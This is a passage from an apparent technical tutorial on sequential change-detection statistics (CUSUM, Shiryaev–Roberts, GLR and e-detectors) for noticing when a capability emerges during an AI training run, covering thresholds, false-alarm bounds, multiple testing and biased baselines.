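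CUSUM minimizes the worst-case average delay, which Gary Lorden defined in 1971 as the expected delay for the least favorable change time and the least favorable data before it. Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal in the limit of rare false alarms, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal among all rules with at least the same average run length. CUSUM is therefore a natural choice for a developer who has no idea when a capability might emerge.

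Shiryaev–Roberts also approaches the best worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. It is exactly optimal when a process runs for a very long time before the change and the operator restarts the detector after each false alarm. That setting fits a factory or a computer network better than a training run, which may have only 100 or 200 checkpoints. Shiryaev first proved the exact optimality for a continuous signal, as *Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models* (2018) recounts. *Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Generalized Shiryaev–Roberts Detection Procedure* (2013) reports the same kind of optimality for a version that starts from a value above zero.

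Shiryaev's rule gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm if the developer's prior for the change time is correct. Earlier runs can supply this prior. For instance, Howe's 30 identical small models all learned to copy at similar times, so a much earlier alarm would have been suspect. Shiryaev–Roberts cannot use this information. *On Asymptotic Optimality in Sequential Changepoint Detection* (2015) finds that it is therefore suboptimal when the prior has an exponential tail, as the constant-$\rho$ prior does, though the loss disappears as $\rho$ approaches zero.

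The constant-$\rho$ prior also assumes that the change is certain to come if the run lasts long enough. If a capability may never emerge, the developer should reserve some prior probability for "never". Otherwise, the posterior probability that the capability has emerged will be too high.

The exact results for CUSUM and Shiryaev's rule assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. The 2015 paper extends Shiryaev's rule to dependent observations, but only in the limit of rare false alarms. The developer still has to know how the observations depend on each other.

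The most obvious source of dependence between checkpoints is that they are all tested on the same questions. In the extreme case, a model that has learned nothing gives the same guesses every time. On about 6% of question sets, 60 or more of those guesses would be right by chance. Every checkpoint would then add a positive amount to the CUSUM total, and the detector would raise an alarm within 45 checkpoints although nothing had changed. Real models change some of their guesses, so the problem is usually milder, but a threshold calculated for independent answers can still be far too low.

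### When the new level is unknown

A developer rarely knows in advance that accuracy will rise to exactly 35%. If it rises to 60%, a single checkpoint adds about 29 to the CUSUM total, which is enough to set off the alarm. But if it rises only to 28%, each checkpoint subtracts 1.8 on average, and the detector will probably miss the change for a long time. The simplest remedy is to design the detector for the smallest rise that matters.

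A more flexible method is the generalized likelihood ratio, or GLR. For every possible starting point, it estimates the new accuracy from the scores since then and uses that estimate in the likelihood ratio. If a model has answered $N$ questions since the starting point with average accuracy $\hat p$ above 25%, the log-likelihood ratio is

$N\left[\hat p \ln\frac{\hat p}{0.25} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{0.75}\right]$.

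The GLR statistic is the largest value over all starting points. At checkpoint 8 in the table, the largest value comes from starting at checkpoint 7, with 138 right answers out of 400 (34.5%). The statistic is 8.96, almost the same as for CUSUM, which had the advantage of being given the true level.

This flexibility raises the statistic even when nothing has changed, because the GLR uses whichever accuracy best fits the recent scores. At checkpoint 3, the score of 63, which was high by chance, gives a GLR of 2.1 and a CUSUM of 1.6. The GLR therefore needs a higher threshold for the same rate of false alarms.

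The GLR also has no simple recursion, so the computation grows with the length of the series. Wang and Xie therefore discuss sliding windows, which consider only the last $w$ observations. The right window length depends on the size of the change, which the developer doesn't know. After a rise to 30%, each checkpoint adds about 1.3 to the log-likelihood ratio on average, so a window of three checkpoints would usually contain too little evidence to reach 6.9. A window may be unavoidable for a data stream with millions of observations, but there is little reason to use one for a training run with 154 checkpoints, because a computer can try every starting point almost instantly.

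A mixture avoids choosing a best-fitting level. The developer runs a Shiryaev–Roberts detector for each of several possible new levels and averages the results with weights fixed in advance. With ten equally weighted levels, the average is at least a tenth of the best detector's value, so its logarithm is at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ lower. That difference is about half a checkpoint of evidence in the 200-question example. Another option is adaptive CUSUM, which estimates the new level as the data come in.

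### E-processes and e-detectors

These methods still need a probability model for the scores before the change, and the earlier sections gave several reasons to doubt any such model. E-processes can work with much weaker assumptions. Ramdas and colleagues explain them through betting. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against a null hypothesis, such as "the model is still guessing". Before each result, the gambler chooses a bet whose expected payout under the null hypothesis is no more than the stake. The gambler reinvests everything and can never go into debt. If the null hypothesis is true, no strategy can raise the expected wealth above one dollar, so great wealth is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

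In general, an e-process is a series of nonnegative numbers $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ for which

$\mathbb{E}_P[E_\sigma] \le 1$

for every distribution $P$ that the null hypothesis allows and every stopping time $\sigma$. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only the data so far, including "stop as soon as the evidence looks good". This solves the problem of repeated testing, since the bound holds however often the developer looks.

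The likelihood ratio is the best-known example. For a guessing model, the expected ratio for one answer is 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × 0.867 = 1, so the ratio is a fair bet. Ramdas and colleagues note that, when both distributions are known, it is also the bet that makes the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grow fastest.

An e-process tests whether the null hypothesis has held since a fixed starting point, while a change can come at any time. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, therefore start a new e-process at every checkpoint, as if the gambler received a fresh dollar each time. Write $\Lambda_t^{(j)}$ for the value at checkpoint $t$ of the e-process that began at checkpoint $j$. They combine these values by adding them or by taking the largest:

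$M_t^{SR} = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\Lambda_t^{(j)}$ and $M_t^{CU} = \max_{1\le j\le t}\Lambda_t^{(j)}$.

The resulting detectors are called e-SR and e-CUSUM. When the bets are likelihood ratios, these are the classical Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM rules, but any other valid bets also work.

Both statistics are e-detectors, which means that when nothing changes,

$\mathbb{E}[M_\sigma] \le \mathbb{E}[\sigma]$

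for every stopping time $\sigma$. For the sum, the reason is that each dollar has an expected value of at most one dollar later on, so the gambler's expected total is at most the number of dollars received. The maximum is never larger than the sum, so it satisfies the same bound. If the detector raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches 1,000, the bound implies that the expected time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 checkpoints. The developer doesn't need a simulation or a long record of earlier scores to know this. However, it is only an average, and as *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out, a bound on the average alone still permits many early false alarms.

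With the same threshold, e-SR never raises the alarm later than e-CUSUM, because e-SR's sum is always at least as large as e-CUSUM's maximum. Shin and colleagues recommend e-SR unless the developer knows enough about the pre-change scores to calculate a lower threshold for e-CUSUM.

A weighted average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so mixtures work well with this approach. The GLR uses the best-fitting level instead, which in general does not produce an e-detector.

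Shin and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation. The data were single successes and failures, with a success rate that rose from 50% to 60%, and the target average run length was 500. A CUSUM detector that was given the new rate had the shortest worst-case average delay, 91.3 observations, compared with 123.7 for the GLR. Both had thresholds tuned to this exact problem. The e-SR detector was given only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%, and used the general threshold without tuning. Its delays were still competitive, and for later changes they were shorter than the CUSUM's. Shin and colleagues suggest this is because e-SR adds its e-processes together. The simulation had independent data and a single sudden change, so it shows that the weaker assumptions need not slow detection much in an easy case.

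### Scores between 0 and 1

The most useful version for test scores assumes only that each score $X_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and that its expected value, given all earlier scores, is at most $m$ before the change. Shin and colleagues multiply the gambler's wealth at each step by

$L_t = 1 + \lambda\left(\frac{X_t}{m} - 1\right)$,

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the wealth at stake. Wealth grows when the score is above $m$ and shrinks when it is below. Before the change, the expected value of $L_t$ is at most 1 whatever the shape of the distribution. The statistic then follows the familiar recursion $M_t = L_t(M_{t-1}+1)$. Since the best $\lambda$ depends on the unknown new level, Shin and colleagues average over many values.

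Scores may depend on each other, and their noise may vary during the run. They may also drift, as long as the expected score stays at or below $m$. The slow decline in accuracy that van der Wal and colleagues saw in most of their runs would meet this condition.

A lucky set of questions can still cause a false alarm by raising a guessing model's expected score above 25%. Setting $m$ a few points above the guessing level gives some protection but delays detection of small rises.

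The weak assumptions also make detection slower. In the 200-question example, a jump to 35% multiplies the wealth by at most about 1.4 per checkpoint, even when nearly all of it is bet. If the jump comes at the first checkpoint, e-SR takes about 17 checkpoints to reach 1,000, compared with two for CUSUM. e-SR is slow because it has to remain valid for every distribution with the right mean, including one in which the model scores 100% a quarter of the time and 0% otherwise.

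A better betting strategy would not shorten the detection delay much. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) gives a lower bound on the delay for this problem and constructs a Shiryaev–Roberts mixture that reaches it as the required average run length grows.

The developer can recover most of the speed by betting on each answer separately. With $m$ = 0.25 and $\lambda$ = 2/15, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a wrong one by 0.867, exactly as in the likelihood ratio. The questions can differ in difficulty, provided the average chance of a right answer is at most 25%. But this version requires the 200 answers at a checkpoint to be independent, given the earlier results. A model that switches from mostly answering "A" to mostly answering "B", much as models do with "yes" and "no" on BoolQ, would violate this condition. The developer therefore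 has to decide whether such swings are likely enough to justify a detector that is several times slower.

Shin and colleagues tested the method for bounded data on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. They assumed that no game was won or lost by more than 80 points and rescaled the team's margin in each game to lie between 0 and 1. They wanted to detect a rise in the expected margin from at most −1 point to more than +1, and set the threshold at 1,000 games, or more than 12 seasons. The e-SR detector, an average over 190 bet sizes, raised its alarm on March 10, 2015, during the first season after LeBron James returned to the team. With the same threshold, e-CUSUM did so on February 6, 2016. Nobody knows exactly when the team's true strength changed, so the example cannot measure the delay, but it does show that the method can handle noisy data whose distribution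 varies from season to season.

### Detectors that need no fixed baseline

The bounded-score detector still requires a value for $m$. The guessing rate is a natural starting point for a multiple-choice test. There may be no obvious choice for an internal measurement of the model, or for a score whose level was unknown when monitoring began.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, remove this requirement. Earlier e-detectors divide the possible distributions in advance into those that can occur before the change and those that can occur after. Saha and Ramdas allow any distribution in a broad class on either side, as long as the two differ. For each distribution $R$ that could have produced the whole series, they calculate a sum of e-processes that tests $R$, and then take the smallest of these sums:

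$D_t = \inf_R \sum_{s=1}^{t} M_{s:t}^{R}$.

Here $M_{s:t}^{R}$ is the evidence against $R$ from checkpoints $s$ to $t$. The detector raises an alarm only when the data contradict every explanation without a change, which for test scores means that no constant level fits the whole series. A developer does not have to specify the old level, the new level or the direction of the change, so the detector can also catch the loss of a capability.

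The detector has to estimate the level before the change from the run itself, so it needs enough checkpoints before the change. If the capability is present from the first checkpoint, the series looks the same as one with no change. The delay guarantees in the paper's main examples therefore apply to changes that come late relative to the logarithm of the threshold.

Drift is also a bigger problem for this method than for the method of Shin and colleagues. Its main version assumes that observations before the change are independent and share one distribution, so a slow decline in accuracy can itself count as a change. Saha and Ramdas extend it to binary observations that each depend only on the previous one, but this is still far from a realistic model of training checkpoints. The method suits a signal that is flat at an unknown level. The method of Shin and colleagues is safer when the developer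 can name a ceiling that the score should stay under.

Some signals are too complex for even this approach, such as the full text of a model's answers or thousands of internal activations, because a developer couldn't write down a distribution for them. For such signals, Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, train a classifier on earlier data labeled as coming from the "no change" condition or from one or more "changed" conditions. During monitoring, the classifier labels each new observation, and the e-process bets on the labels.

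At each step, the method compares the "no change" label with the most common label so far. The gambler's wealth rises when the classifier gives the most common label and falls when it gives "no change". If "no change" is the most common label, the wealth stays the same. Restarting the process at each observation and taking the maximum wealth across the restarts gives an e-detector. An implementation should also restart the label counts each time. Otherwise, after a long period without a change, "no change" would remain the most common label even once a change occurred, and the detector's bets would have no effect.

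The classifier can be fairly inaccurate, as long as it gives the correct label more often than any other label in each condition. Hsu and Shekhar call this property separability. In one of their tests of the underlying method, a small neural network sorted ten-dimensional data into three groups and was right only 48% to 56% of the time, which was enough. Accuracy does affect how quickly a change is detected. If the classifier gives the correct label more often than "no change" by a margin $\Delta$ after the change, their bound on the average delay grows roughly as $1/\Delta^2$, so halving the margin makes the bound about four times as large.

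Hsu and Shekhar tested their change detector on synthetic data, not on training runs. To apply it to training, a developer would need earlier runs with and without the capability, and the new run would have to resemble them. If the classifier learned from small models and labels most checkpoints of a larger model "changed" from the start, the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds. According to the paper, the method still works despite such a mismatch if the share of labels that shift is less than half the classifier's smallest margin. For the small network, the smallest margin was about 21 percentage points, so a shift of up to about 10 points would meet this condition. Measuring the shift requires data from the new kind of run, and a developer training a larger model for the first time will have very little.

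## Setting the threshold and controlling false alarms

With a threshold of 1,000, an e-detector runs for at least 1,000 checkpoints on average before a false alarm. But a developer is usually watching one run of perhaps 100 checkpoints and wants to know how likely that run is to produce a false alarm, which can't be determined from the average alone.

### The average and the single run

Let $N$ be the checkpoint at which the detector raises its alarm, and let the subscript $\infty$ mean that nothing ever changes. The average run length is $\mathbb{E}_\infty[N]$. For a run of $T$ checkpoints, the run-level false-alarm probability is $\mathbb{P}_\infty(N \le T)$.

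Suppose a detector raises a false alarm at the first checkpoint half the time and at checkpoint 2,000 otherwise. Its average run length is $(1 + 2{,}000)/2 \approx 1{,}000$, but half of all 100-checkpoint runs would still contain a false alarm.

Statisticians mostly use the average anyway. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that they do so because the probability of an alarm before the change is not well defined when the change time is unknown and has no prior distribution. Fixing the length of the run and assuming no change avoids this problem.

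*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that, at high thresholds, the run lengths of the classical CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts rules are approximately exponentially distributed, so the average run length is enough to estimate the chance of a false alarm within a given period. With an average of 1,000 checkpoints, the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 is $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or about 9.5%. But this result relies on a model of the scores before the change, which a developer may not have.

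### Two bounds for e-detectors

The defining property of an e-detector, $\mathbb{E}_\infty[M_\sigma] \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[\sigma]$, gives a bound on a single run without such a model. Shin and colleagues apply this at the moment of the alarm, when the statistic has reached the threshold $c$:

$c \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[M_N] \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[N]$.

The average run length is therefore at least $c$. For the second bound, stop at the alarm or at checkpoint $T$, whichever comes first. If the alarm comes first, the statistic is at least $c$, and otherwise it is at least zero, so

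$c\,\mathbb{P}_\infty(N \le T) \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[M_{\min(N,T)}] \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[\min(N,T)] \le T$.

Dividing by $c$ shows that the chance of a false alarm within $T$ checkpoints is at most $T/c$. An e-detector with a threshold of 1,000 therefore raises a false alarm at the first checkpoint with probability at most 1/1,000, which rules out the detector in the example above.

In a run of 100 checkpoints, a threshold of 1,000 allows a 10% chance of a false alarm. Lowering this to 5% requires $c$ = 2,000, or 7.6 on the logarithmic scale, an increase of 0.7. In the 200-question example, where each checkpoint after the change adds 4.95 on average, this increase delays detection by only about 0.14 of a checkpoint.

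The length of a run is not always fixed in advance. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that the bound also holds for a run that ends at a stopping time $\sigma$:

$\mathbb{P}_\infty(N \le \sigma) \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[\sigma]/c$.

For instance, a developer may keep training as long as the loss is falling. If the expected length of the training run is 150 checkpoints, a threshold of 2,000 allows a 7.5% chance of a false alarm. The decision to continue may even depend on the test scores, if it uses only data already available.

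Ramdas also proves the converse, that any detector satisfying this inequality for every stopping time is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold. A developer who wants the guarantee therefore loses nothing by considering only e-detectors. Other detectors can meet the same target for the average run length while violating the inequality. Ramdas constructs one that is more likely to catch a change at the first observation than any e-detector with the same target, but has a longer worst-case delay for later changes.

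The bound often overstates the false-alarm risk. For a Shiryaev–Roberts detector built from correct likelihood ratios, the average run length equals the expected value of the statistic at the alarm. With 200 answers per checkpoint, the statistic overshoots the threshold, so its expected value at the alarm is usually well above $c$.

### Measuring the delay

Raising the threshold lengthens the detection delay by an amount that can depend on when the change happens. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Gary Lorden's work, notes that no detector meeting a required average run length minimizes the expected delay for every possible change time. Researchers therefore compare detectors by their worst-case delay.

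The conditional delay averages over runs in which the detector has not yet raised an alarm when the change comes, and then takes the least favorable change time $\tau$. Counting the first changed checkpoint as one, it is

$\sup_\tau \mathbb{E}_\tau[N - \tau + 1 \mid N \ge \tau]$.

Lorden's worst-case delay also assumes the least favorable scores before the change, so it is never smaller than the conditional delay. For CUSUM, these are scores that leave the statistic at zero just before the change.

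In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) simulated a rise of half a standard deviation, with every detector set to an average run length of 1,000. All were slowest when the change came at the first observation, because their statistics start far below the threshold. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but Shiryaev–Roberts and Shiryaev's rule were faster for later changes. Most capabilities that developers worry about will probably not emerge at the first checkpoint, which modestly favors Shiryaev–Roberts.

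Some delays can also be long even when the average is short. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) therefore uses latency instead of average delay. Latency is the number of observations within which a detector catches a change with a stated probability, no matter when the change happens. In the 200-question example with a threshold of 2,000, CUSUM's average delay is just over two checkpoints, but by a normal approximation it needs four to catch the change with 95% probability. A developer planning how far a run may continue before someone reacts should use the four-checkpoint figure.

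### Runs with no planned end

With a constant threshold, the bound $T/c$ on the false-alarm probability grows with the length of the run and eventually reaches 100%. Huang and Veeravalli point out that the actual false-alarm probability of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts with constant thresholds also approaches 100% as the run gets longer.

To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the developer can give each possible starting point a weight $w_j$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. In the betting picture, the gambler divides a single dollar among all the checkpoints instead of receiving a fresh dollar at each one. The weighted sum is an e-process, so if the developer raises an alarm when it reaches $1/\alpha$, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$.

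An endless run has infinitely many starting points, so late ones must get very small weights. One choice is $w_j = 1/[j(j+1)]$. With $\alpha$ = 5%, the alarm is certain to trigger once the evidence since a change at checkpoint $j$ reaches $20\,j(j+1)$. This table shows the logarithm of that value and the approximate delay in the 200-question example, which is the logarithm divided by 4.95.

| Change at checkpoint | Log evidence needed | Approximate delay in checkpoints |
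|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 21.4 | 4.3 |

The requirement grows with the logarithm of the change time. Huang and Veeravalli show that, for fixed false-alarm and latency probabilities, the latency of any detector must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon.

A training run usually has a planned length, so its developer can avoid this drawback. Giving each of 100 checkpoints a weight of 1/100 sets the threshold at $20 \times 100 = 2{,}000$ for every checkpoint, the same as before. The weights can also reflect a guess about timing. If the developer puts half the total weight on the 20 checkpoints where emergence seems most likely, the threshold falls to 800 there and rises to 3,200 at the other 80. A wrong guess delays detection slightly, but the false-alarm bound still holds. Shiryaev's rule, in contrast, relies on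 its prior for both detection speed and the false-alarm bound.

### Thresholds from simulation

A developer who can simulate the scores of an unchanged model may be able to use a lower threshold. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett, 2026) does this for health data from smartphones. It aims to limit the sequential family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm within a moving window, such as the next 14 days. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes a similar limit on false alarms in any batch of successive observations. Citing earlier work by Tze Leung Lai, it calls this limit stricter than one on the average run length when the batch size is suitable.

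Their detector produces a p-value every day, and these p-values are highly correlated because consecutive days share much of their data. The team simulates 1,000 series without a change and records the smallest p-value in each window. For a target false-alarm rate of 20%, the cutoff is the value that 20% of these minimums fall below. Bonferroni's correction instead divides the 20% equally among the days, and Šidák's is a slightly less strict version that treats the days as independent. The next table compares these methods with an unadjusted 5% test applied every day, using new simulated data with one measurement a day and a 14-day window.

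| Method | Series without a change that raised an alarm | Rises of one standard deviation that it detected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cutoff | 22% | 57% |
| Unadjusted | 31% | 64% |
| Bonferroni | 11% | 45% |
| Šidák | 12% | 47% |

The simulated cutoff came close to its target false-alarm rate and detected more real changes than the two corrections, which use only part of the allowed rate because they ignore the correlation. The cutoff was also similar with 30, 60 or 100 days of baseline data, which is encouraging for short training runs.

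If the window covers a whole training run, the sequential family-wise error rate is the probability of any false alarm during that run, but simulating the run is difficult. Martin and colleagues drew independent values from a known normal distribution and warn that gradual changes may violate their assumption of a stable baseline. Checkpoint scores are correlated and can drift, so a developer without a large sample of earlier data is safer with the general threshold.

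### Many capabilities at once

Suppose a developer monitors 20 capabilities and allows each detector a 5% chance of a false alarm during the run. If the detectors are independent and each reaches that limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Limiting each detector to 0.25% keeps the total chance at or below 5%, even if the capabilities are correlated. This stricter limit requires $c = 100/0.0025 = 40{,}000$, or 10.6 on the logarithmic scale, and raises the average delay in the 200-question example from about two checkpoints to about three.

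The count should include every signal that can raise an alarm. If the developer tests each of the 20 capabilities with three different prompts and responds to an alarm from any of them, there are 60 detectors. The threshold is then 120,000, or 11.7 on the logarithmic scale.

A developer who screens hundreds of skills may tolerate a few false reports if most reports are correct. The false discovery rate measures this as the expected share of reported changes that are false, with the share set to zero when there are no reports.

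Controlling the false discovery rate conflicts with the usual way of setting detectors. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any procedure with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing ever changes. If someone waits for that first alarm and reports it, every reported change is false, so the false discovery rate is 100%, however long the wait.

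They therefore introduced "error over patience", which divides the error rate by the expected monitoring time:

$\mathrm{EOP} = \sup \dfrac{\text{error rate at } \sigma}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}$,

where the supremum covers all change times and all stopping times $\sigma$ with finite expectation. A procedure that makes a false report after a long wait gets a better value than one that does so immediately. If EOP is at most $\alpha$ and the expected monitoring time is at most $B$, the error rate is at most $\alpha B$. For a false discovery rate of 5% in a run of 100 checkpoints, the developer sets $\alpha = 0.05/100 = 0.0005$.

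Dandapanthula and Ramdas rank the e-detectors from highest to lowest value and report the top $r$, where $r$ is the largest number for which the $r$-th value is at least $K/(\alpha r)$ and $K$ is the number of capabilities. With 20 capabilities and $\alpha = 0.0005$, reporting only one requires a value of at least 40,000, but the developer can report five if five detectors reach 8,000. The capabilities need not be independent, but each e-detector must remain valid when the decision to stop uses results from the others.

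Their simulations show how much these adjustments matter. They ran 100 data streams for 400 observations, with a 5% error target.

- Separate Shiryaev–Roberts detectors, adjusted for the length of the run but not for the number of streams, raised a false alarm in 97% of the runs without a change.
- Both the ranking method and a common threshold for all 100 streams reduced this to about 3%.
- When 50 streams changed together, the ranking method took 77 observations on average to identify 80% of them, compared with 112 for the common threshold.

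Another experiment without changes tested an existing procedure that keeps the false discovery rate at 5% at any time fixed in advance. When the procedure could stop at its first report, it made a false report in 91% of runs. Its guarantee does not cover a developer who reads the results as soon as something seems to have happened.

For a short list of dangerous capabilities, where any alarm would pause the run, it is more useful to control the chance of even one false alarm. The false discovery rate suits a broad screen in which someone checks each report afterwards. If the developer only needs to know that something has changed, a detector can pool the evidence from all the tests. Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that pooled detectors usually raised an alarm sooner, especially when many streams changed. However, a pooled alarm doesn't identify which capability changed.

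### When the baseline is wrong

All of these guarantees can fail if the null hypothesis misdescribes a model without the capability. As the previous section explained, a model that repeats the same lucky guesses at every checkpoint can set off an alarm. A preference for one answer letter can have this effect. If a model always answers "A" and that is right for 62 of the 200 questions, it scores 31% at every checkpoint, and a detector that expects 25% adds

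$0.480 \times 62 - 28.6 \approx 1.1$

to the log evidence each time. The CUSUM total passes 6.9 at the seventh checkpoint, although the model never improved.

Such a test isn't unusual. If the correct letters were assigned at random, any given letter would be correct on 62 or more of the 200 questions in about 3% of tests, and at least one of the four letters would reach that count in about one test in eight.

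Raising the threshold barely helps. Even a threshold of 40,000 delays the false alarm only until the tenth checkpoint. To avoid a false alarm for 100 checkpoints, the logarithm of the threshold would have to exceed 111, and a real jump to 35% would then take about 23 checkpoints to detect.

Using fresh questions at each checkpoint removes the problem, because the letter "A" is then right 25% of the time on average, but 100 checkpoints would need 20,000 questions. Reusing the questions and shuffling the options each time works equally well against letter bias. Shuffling doesn't prevent other shortcuts, though. If the right option tends to be the longest, a model that always chooses the longest will beat 25%, and fresh questions with the same flaw won't help.

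A wider null hypothesis, such as a higher ceiling $m$ in the bounded-score detector, covers more of these cases. Suppose it allows scores of up to 31%, and the detector compares 31% with 35%. The model that always answers "A" then lowers the evidence at each checkpoint. But a real jump to 35% adds only about 0.73 to the evidence per checkpoint instead of 4.95, so the evidence takes around ten checkpoints to reach 7.6. A detector designed for a jump to 60% would still need only one checkpoint. A wide null therefore suits capabilities that arrive as a large rise in the score.

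Another option is to use the null hypothesis that the model's answer letters are independent of the correct letters, instead of a null hypothesis about scores. A model that guesses "A" more often than other letters still satisfies this null, so its preference does not count as evidence against it. Shin and colleagues list a change from independence to dependence among the problems that e-detectors can handle. The standard guarantee for such a detector still requires new or reshuffled questions at each checkpoint.

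The detectors of Saha and Ramdas, which need no baseline, also tolerate a constant score of 31%. They may raise an alarm if the model switches to answering "A" halfway through the run and its score rises from 25% to 31%. The change is real, but the developer has to look at the answers to see that it isn't a new capability.

Developers can also set the threshold from negative runs, in which the capability does not emerge. They record the detector's highest value in each run and use the largest of these peaks as the threshold. With 19 negative runs that are comparable to the new run, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. To monitor 20 capabilities, developers can take the highest peak across all the capabilities in each run, and 19 runs are still enough.

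That 5% is an average over possible sets of negative runs. About one set in seven would give a threshold with a false-alarm chance above 10%. The 5% figure also assumes that the new run resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if the model is much larger. If a negative run contains the model that always answers "A", its peak of about 111 becomes the threshold, which makes the detector too slow to be useful. The developer should correct the test before using negative runs to set a threshold.

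### Thresholds from costs

Nothing in the statistics makes 5% the right level. It depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the capability has emerged, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of failing to act on a real emergence. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Raising the alarm is cheaper when

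$p > \dfrac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$.

Shiryaev's rule raises an alarm once the probability that a change has occurred reaches a set level. In the invented run from the previous section, where accuracy rose at checkpoint 7, treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad puts that level at 50%, and the alarm comes at checkpoint 8. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the level is 10% and the alarm comes at checkpoint 7. If it is 99 times as bad, the level is 1% and a false alarm comes at checkpoint 3.

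The formula treats each checkpoint as a final decision, but a developer who waits will soon have another 200 answers. The rule therefore tends to raise alarms too early if $C_M$ includes all the harm from never noticing the capability. Shiryaev's formulation instead assigns a loss to each checkpoint of delay. Halme and Koivunen explain that the best rule is still to raise an alarm when the posterior probability passes a fixed level, though finding that level usually takes numerical work. If $C_M$ is the loss from one more checkpoint of delay, the formula gives an upper limit on that level, because above the limit the expected loss from waiting even once is greater than the expected loss from a false alarm.

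With a 1% prior chance of emergence at each checkpoint, a conventional Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of 2,000 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 that the capability has emerged, or a probability of 95%. Waiting for that much evidence makes sense only if a false alarm is at least 20 times as harmful as one more checkpoint of delay. This may be true if an alarm stops an expensive run for a week. If the alarm only triggers a larger test, a much lower threshold is better, and the developer can reserve the higher one for stopping the run.

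The harm from a delay may also grow faster than the delay itself, for example if a model with a dangerous skill is gaining access to more systems. Halme and Koivunen describe a result by H. Vincent Poor that when the penalty for delay grows by a factor $\beta$ with each observation, the best detector is a modified CUSUM that adds $\ln\beta$ to the statistic each time. If the harm doubles at every checkpoint, the addition is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The threshold then has to be higher to keep the same average run length.

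These calculations need a prior and an estimate of the harm, and both may be little more than guesses for a capability that no earlier model has had. The bound $T/c$ needs neither, so a developer can use it to limit false alarms and then check whether the resulting delay is acceptable under several assumptions about the harm.

### How often to test

In the bound $T/c$, $T$ is the number of tests, not training steps. Ramdas calls this an exposure clock, which advances only when the developer collects a new result. More frequent testing therefore requires a higher threshold, but the delay in training steps can still be much shorter. The table compares three plans for a run of 500,000 steps with a 5% limit on false alarms. The delay for a jump from 25% to 35% is the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average evidence per step.

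| Test plan | Total questions asked | Threshold | Approximate delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions every 5,000 steps | 20,000 | 2,000 | 7,700 |
| 200 questions every 1,000 steps | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,900 |
| 40 questions every 1,000 steps | 20,000 | 10,000 | 9,300 |

Testing five times as often shortens the delay by about three-quarters if each test stays the same size. Spreading the same 20,000 questions over more checkpoints does not shorten the delay for this small jump. The real delays are somewhat longer because the table leaves out the wait for the next checkpoint and the overshoot past the threshold.

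Frequent small tests detect large jumps sooner. If accuracy jumps to 60%, the first plan detects it at the next checkpoint, on average 2,500 steps later. The third plan typically needs two checkpoints, but detects the jump after only about 1,500 steps.

These figures also assume that answers at different checkpoints are independent. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are more alike than checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, so when the questions stay the same, each additional test provides less new information than an independent test would, and its errors are more likely to repeat earlier ones.

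One proposal is to test more often as training proceeds, especially once the run approaches the compute used to train the strongest earlier models. Suppose the developer spends 20 of the 100 tests on the first half of the run and 80 on the second. The threshold remains 2,000 because the total number of tests is the same. The approximate delay rises from 7,700 to 19,200 steps in the first half and falls to 4,800 in the second.

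This trade makes sense for capabilities that earlier models lacked, if they are likely to emerge late, but it would work badly for basic skills. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small models that did better than guessing on some tests after about 1,000 of their 143,000 steps, so a schedule with few early tests could miss the whole transition.

The testing schedule can also depend on the results so far. A developer might normally test every fifth saved checkpoint and switch to testing every checkpoint once the CUSUM total passes 3. Ramdas's version of the bound allows this as long as the decision to run a test depends only on earlier results, and it replaces $T$ with the expected number of tests. The extra tests fall mostly where the evidence is already rising, so a run with no change uses few of them.

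## Dating the change after it has been detected

In the invented run used to compare the detectors, accuracy rose at checkpoint 7 and CUSUM raised its alarm at checkpoint 8. A developer who wants to know what caused the change, or which saved checkpoints already have a dangerous skill, needs the earlier date. This date is the change point in the monitored signal, and it can differ from the date of emergence if the developer defines emergence as reaching a fixed level of performance.

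### Why the alarm time is a poor date

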